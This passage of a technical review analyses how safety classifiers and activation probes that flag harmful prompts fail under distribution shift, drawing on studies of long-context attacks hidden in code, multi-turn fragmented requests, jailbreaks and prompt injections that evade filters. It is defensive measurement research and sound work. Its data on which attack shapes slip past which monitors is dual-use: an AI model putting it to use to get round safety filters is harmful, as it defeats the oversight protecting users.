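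A low next-token loss on new text does not imply a low miss rate. Suppose one token in a million in the text is a verdict on whether a request is harmful. A model could get every verdict wrong and raise its share of wrong predictions by only 0.0001 percentage points. To bound the miss rate, the developer has to apply the compression formula to verdicts on harmful prompts, counting only the harmful examples in m. With 50,000 such examples, the bound for the 50-token instruction rises from the table's 5.4 points to 7.7.

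### What would settle the question

The margin bound in its present form is worse than a held-out test for certifying a miss rate on the training distribution, even in the best case. Suppose a developer has 50,000 harmful examples. Setting aside 5,000 for testing gives an upper limit 1.7 percentage points above the measured miss rate. The margin bound applied to all 50,000 has a confidence term of 1.8 points, so it would be looser even if the complexity term were zero and every example cleared the margin. Better constants could reverse this only for filters whose complexity term is also below about 2 points.

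Norms might still help developers design filters. Testing this would take a study like that of Jiang and colleagues, but on safety filters. Researchers would train many linear probes, small networks and fine-tuned encoders on the same labelled prompts, varying the training set size, the weight penalty and the layer that supplies the activations. For each filter, they would publish the weight norms, input lengths and margin distribution, and compare the bound on the miss rate with the miss rate measured on fresh harmful prompts, both from the same source and from a different one. The bounds would be useful in practice if they shrank as the training set grew and predicted the better filter when only one design choice changed. If they did so for linear probes but not for fine-tuned encoders, developers would have a reason to prefer probes wherever the two perform about equally well.

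## How far live-like traffic has moved safety classifiers

Even a tight error bound on the training distribution P does not remove the mismatch term. Running the same filter at the same threshold on two sets of harmful prompts gives a lower bound on that term. If the miss rates differ by 30 percentage points, the total variation distance between the sets is at least 0.30, because that distance is the largest difference in probability over all events, and a miss is one such event. Several published experiments allow this calculation, though most used prompts meant to resemble live traffic, not live traffic itself.

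### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

The most detailed results come from Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues reported in January 2026 on tests of probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes almost entirely on short prompts. The 3,175 training examples were 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The validation data, which they used to set thresholds, had only short attacks and ordinary harmless prompts. The test data added long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safeguards). The three datasets had no prompts in common.

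The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise its weighted error on the validation data, and long prompts did not influence the choice. Because ordinary false alarms counted ten times as much as misses, lowering the threshold reduced the weighted error only if it cut the miss rate by more than ten percentage points for each point it added to the false-alarm rate.

The researchers made long attacks by putting a harmful request before, after or among the contents of public code repositories. They built long harmless prompts similarly from real coding requests, and these prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the results for some of the probes and two prompted filters.

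| Filter | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
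| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The mean probe fails because it averages its score over every token. A 100-token request in 900,000 tokens of code contributes about 1/9,000 of the average. A lower threshold for long prompts might recover some of the misses, but a contribution that small would be hard to tell from ordinary variation in the code. The attention probe uses learned weights in its average, but the code apparently still outweighed the request.

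The rolling-attention probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the largest result. Surrounding code can't dilute a harmful window, but the probe has many more chances to produce a high score by accident in a million tokens. This problem was severe for the MultiMax probe, which keeps the highest-scoring single token for each of its 20 heads. It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

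Training on long prompts also works, but it costs 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out of it during training.

The selected probe's 3.03% makes it look somewhat better than it is, because Kramár and colleagues designed the rolling-attention probes to fix this problem with input length and picked one after comparing results on the test data. The same probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories.

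Much shorter additions can also worsen a classifier's performance somewhat. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) tested HERALD, a small classifier that uses the last token's activations at every layer of a model. When they appended harmless text to jailbreak prompts, 50 extra tokens lowered HERALD's F1 score from 86.3 to 85.0, and 200 lowered it to 81.5.

### What the misses imply about distance

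The mean linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, a difference of 85 percentage points. The total variation distance between short and long harmful prompts, TV₁, is therefore at least about 0.85. The published percentages are consistent with samples of about 431 short attacks and 231 long ones, fewer than the 918 and 1,718 that the paper lists. With the smaller samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 82 to 89 percentage points. It would be wider if the same request appeared in several long prompts.

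The true distance is probably 1. The short attacks all have fewer than 10,000 tokens, so length alone should be enough to tell the two sets apart.

Even a distance of 0.85 makes the bound useless for the selected probe. Adding 85 points to its miss rate on short attacks gives an upper limit of 94% for long attacks, but it actually missed only 3% of them. Bounds based on density ratios are little better. The mean probe's misses were 7.2 times as common among long attacks as among short ones, so the cap on the ratio must be at least 7.2. With a cap of 7.2, the upper limit on the selected probe's miss rate is 62%. If the two sets don't overlap at all, no finite cap exists.

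Certifying the finished classifier on held-out data doesn't avoid the problem. The mean probe missed 59 of 431 short attacks, so the exact held-out calculation would give an upper bound of about 17% on its miss rate. That bound is sound for short attacks, but the probe's miss rate on long attacks exceeds it by more than 80 percentage points.

Total variation is the same for the mean probe and the rolling-attention probe because it depends only on the two sets of prompts. Only a measure that also depends on the classifiers can distinguish them. The class-restricted distance D reflects the mean probe's failure. If the class of mean linear probes includes one that flags everything, D for that class is at least 0.85, because the mean probe disagrees with that probe exactly when it misses an attack.

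D may not be small for rolling-attention probes, though, because it is measured on the worst pair in the class. Such a probe could respond to a phrase found in nearly every code repository, and would then flag most long prompts and few short ones. A useful measure would have to exclude such probes, perhaps by considering only probes with low error on short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest validation error. For one design, the chosen run had a weighted test error of 4.5%, while the best of the 100 had 2.2%. Validation error on short prompts was evidently a poor guide to which run would do well on the other test data.

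The effect on a live service also depends on what share of harmful requests are long, which the study doesn't report. Suppose 5% are long and the rest are like the short test attacks. The mean probe's miss rate would rise from 13.7% to 18.0%, close to the 18.7% allowed by the total variation bound, with a distance of at most 0.05. The selected probe's miss rate would be 8.3%, well below the 13.6% allowed by the bound. Total variation is therefore a reasonable measure only while a new kind of input stays rare.

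### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers usually test a filter on new examples from the same datasets that supplied its training examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) removed one dataset at a time, trained a filter on the others and tested it on the one removed. The collection had 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which he merged for these tests. It included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails and other documents, and harmless prompts.

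The main filter was a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its ROC-AUC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets. When each dataset in turn was held out of training, the pooled ROC-AUC was 0.912. On three other language models, the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The pooled figure combines scores from 17 separately trained probes. These scores need not share a scale, so the figure could fall even if each probe ranked its own prompts well. The results for single datasets don't have this problem. On the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was between 1.2 and 25.4 points lower when the whole dataset was left out of training.

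Two of those six contain only one class of prompt, so their accuracies convert directly into miss or false alarm rates. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a secret password, the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. On the Enron emails, which are all harmless, the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, probably because most of the emails left in the training data contained attacks. Fomin used somewhat different samples for the two measurements, but this is unlikely to explain changes of that size.

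The filter's miss rate varied widely between unfamiliar datasets. It missed 1.1% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which are hidden in the output of software tools, and 57.2% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. If the probe trained without HarmBench missed at most 5% of the harmful prompts in its own training sources, the distance between those prompts and HarmBench is at least 0.52.

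The distance between two datasets doesn't predict how much worse a probe will perform when moved from one to the other. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset 89% of the time from the same activations the probe used, which suggests that most pairs of datasets are far apart in total variation. The probe still performed well under some of these shifts, but not under others. Performance also depended on the underlying language model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, while its counterpart on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it.

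Fomin also ran public filters on the same collection. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. Because the same fixed filter was used on both sets, the distance between them is at least 0.68, subject to sampling error. Part of the gap in catch rates may reflect what Llama Guard was designed to block, but this lower bound holds whatever the filter's purpose.

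One possible remedy is to remove whatever reveals a prompt's source. Aaronson and colleagues' theorem would support this if the features that differ between sources were irrelevant to harm. Fomin found the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the source dataset, removed them from every prompt's activations and retrained the probe. Overall accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect on single datasets ranged from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 34. Some information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify harm. Six other standard methods for handling distribution shift did not close the gap either, and the best of the seven gained 0.7 points.

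Changing how the probe gets its input has worked better. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and gave the probe the activations at the end of the instruction. They again left out one dataset at a time, now with 13 datasets, the same Llama model, a newer Gemma and a larger Qwen. They compared each set of attacks with the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes the results easier to interpret than a pooled AUC. On a 100-point scale, the instruction raised the average AUC on unfamiliar attacks by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, where the probe was already close to the maximum AUC. With Llama, the AUC on HarmBench rose from 81 to 91.

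The instruction worked almost as well when it asked for the labels "A" and "B", with no mention of harm. Classifying the message seems to arrange the model's activations in a way that carries over better between datasets. But an instruction to read the message carefully lowered the AUC on Mosscap from 83 to 63, so developers can't assume that any added text will help.

The choice of training data also affects how well classifiers generalise. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD and two simpler classifiers on Aegis, a safety dataset that includes adversarial prompts, and tested them on HarmBench. The classifiers' F1 scores were 8.8 to 15.7 points lower than when they were trained on another dataset, WildGuardMix. They call the WildGuardMix scores "in-distribution", but no classifier was trained on HarmBench, so both sets of scores measure performance on an unfamiliar dataset.

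HERALD, trained on WildGuardMix, scored 97.6 on HarmBench with Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin's probe missed more than half of HarmBench with the same language model. The results aren't strictly comparable because the measures and classifiers differ, but they suggest that whether HarmBench counts as a large shift depends heavily on the training data.

### Conversations and new families of attack

A user can also spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, built a small neural network to detect this. At every turn, it measures eight features, such as how far the conversation has drifted from its opening topic, and updates a score for the whole conversation.

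They tested the network on 2,000 conversations generated from templates, each with eight user turns. The harmful ones belonged to five families. In one, the user asks for a forbidden procedure in fragments, and in another, the user hides the harmful turn between long harmless ones. On new conversations from the same five families, the network caught every harmful one at a threshold that flagged at most 1% of 1,000 ordinary conversations.

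The researchers then tested the network on a family they had left out of training. After training on the other four, its average AUC was 0.647, where 0.5 is chance. After training on only two families, it was 0.259, so the network usually ranked harmful conversations below harmless ones. This happened even though the training method penalised the network for learning features that identify the family. A second method with the same aim gave average AUCs of 0.635 and 0.385.

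A test on conversations written by people was more encouraging. It used 750 conversations in which testers gradually escalated towards a harmful request and 222 ordinary ones, all with three user turns. The network, trained only on artificial conversations, reached an AUC of 0.919. But the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so the network may partly have recognised the collection instead of the harm, as Fomin's results show can easily happen.

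Mishra and colleagues also ran two public fine-tuned filters, Qwen3Guard and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, on both kinds of conversation. Both separated the artificial conversations almost perfectly, with nearly identical results. On the conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.997, while Llama Guard 3 had only 0.695. No distance between the two sets could have predicted this difference between the filters.

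### Natural shifts and constructed ones

These experiments show that filters can fail badly on unfamiliar prompts. They are weaker evidence of how often such prompts appear in live traffic, because the researchers constructed most of the shifts.

| Test | Material from ordinary use | Material that researchers wrote, generated or assembled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini probes, short harmless prompts | Traffic from one Google product in training and another in testing | The separation of coding prompts from other prompts |
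| Gemini probes, long prompts | The coding requests in the harmless set | All the attacks, and the code around every request |
| Gemini probes, multi-turn attacks | None | All the conversations |
| Fomin's tests | Some harmless sources, such as the Enron emails | Most of the attacks, and the choice of datasets |
| Mishra and colleagues, families left out | None | All the conversations |
| Mishra and colleagues, conversations written by people | The harmless conversations | The testers' attacks |

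Nearly all the material from ordinary use is harmless. The most natural shift in the table is from one Google product to another. The selected probe flagged only 0.7% of harmless coding prompts from the second product, and the mean linear probe only 1.05%. An operator could have estimated these rates by counting flags on live traffic. None of the studies compares harmful prompts from training with harmful requests that a service received.

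The constructed shifts could be too severe or too mild. An operator who knows that users send long documents would probably include some in training, so leaving them out entirely may exaggerate the problem. On the other hand, Fomin points out that if the datasets share construction methods, testing across them will understate the change a filter meets in use.

Users who adapt to the filter pose a separate problem. Their requests depend on which filter the operator deploys, so no distance fixed in advance can bound the mismatch between training data and live traffic.

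### Data that would settle the question

An operator could measure the mismatch directly by freezing a filter and its threshold, labelling a random sample of live requests, and comparing the filter's miss rate on that sample with its miss rate on held-out harmful prompts from the training source. Reviewers would have to label the requests without knowing the filter's outputs, and the sample would have to include requests the filter passed.

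If one request in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 requests to find 300 harmful ones. If the true miss rate is 10%, those 300 would give an estimate of it with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a small shift from the changes in these experiments.

Sampling suspicious requests more heavily would reduce the work, but less than one might hope. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, and a second filter ranks 800 of these among its 10,000 most suspicious. Reviewers could label all 10,000, plus 20,000 chosen at random from the remaining 990,000. They would find the 800 and about four of the other 200. The estimate would then depend heavily on those four labels, each standing for about 50 harmful requests of the kind that filters are most likely to miss.

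The operator should also publish the distribution of the filter's scores on both sets of harmful requests. Whatever threshold another operator chooses, the miss rate can't change by more than the largest gap between the two distributions. Leong's monitor computed the same statistic on unlabelled traffic. Separate results by prompt length, number of turns and language would show which kinds of request cause the change and how common they are.

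One such measurement would cover only one service and one period. Several operators would need to repeat it every month, keeping the filter unchanged, and run a linear probe, a fine-tuned classifier and a prompted model on the same labelled requests. If the miss rates of all three stayed within a few points of their held-out values, it would be reasonable to assume a small mismatch term for that kind of traffic. If only some filters stayed that close, as on the long Gemini prompts, the developer would need to estimate a separate mismatch term for each filter from labelled live requests.
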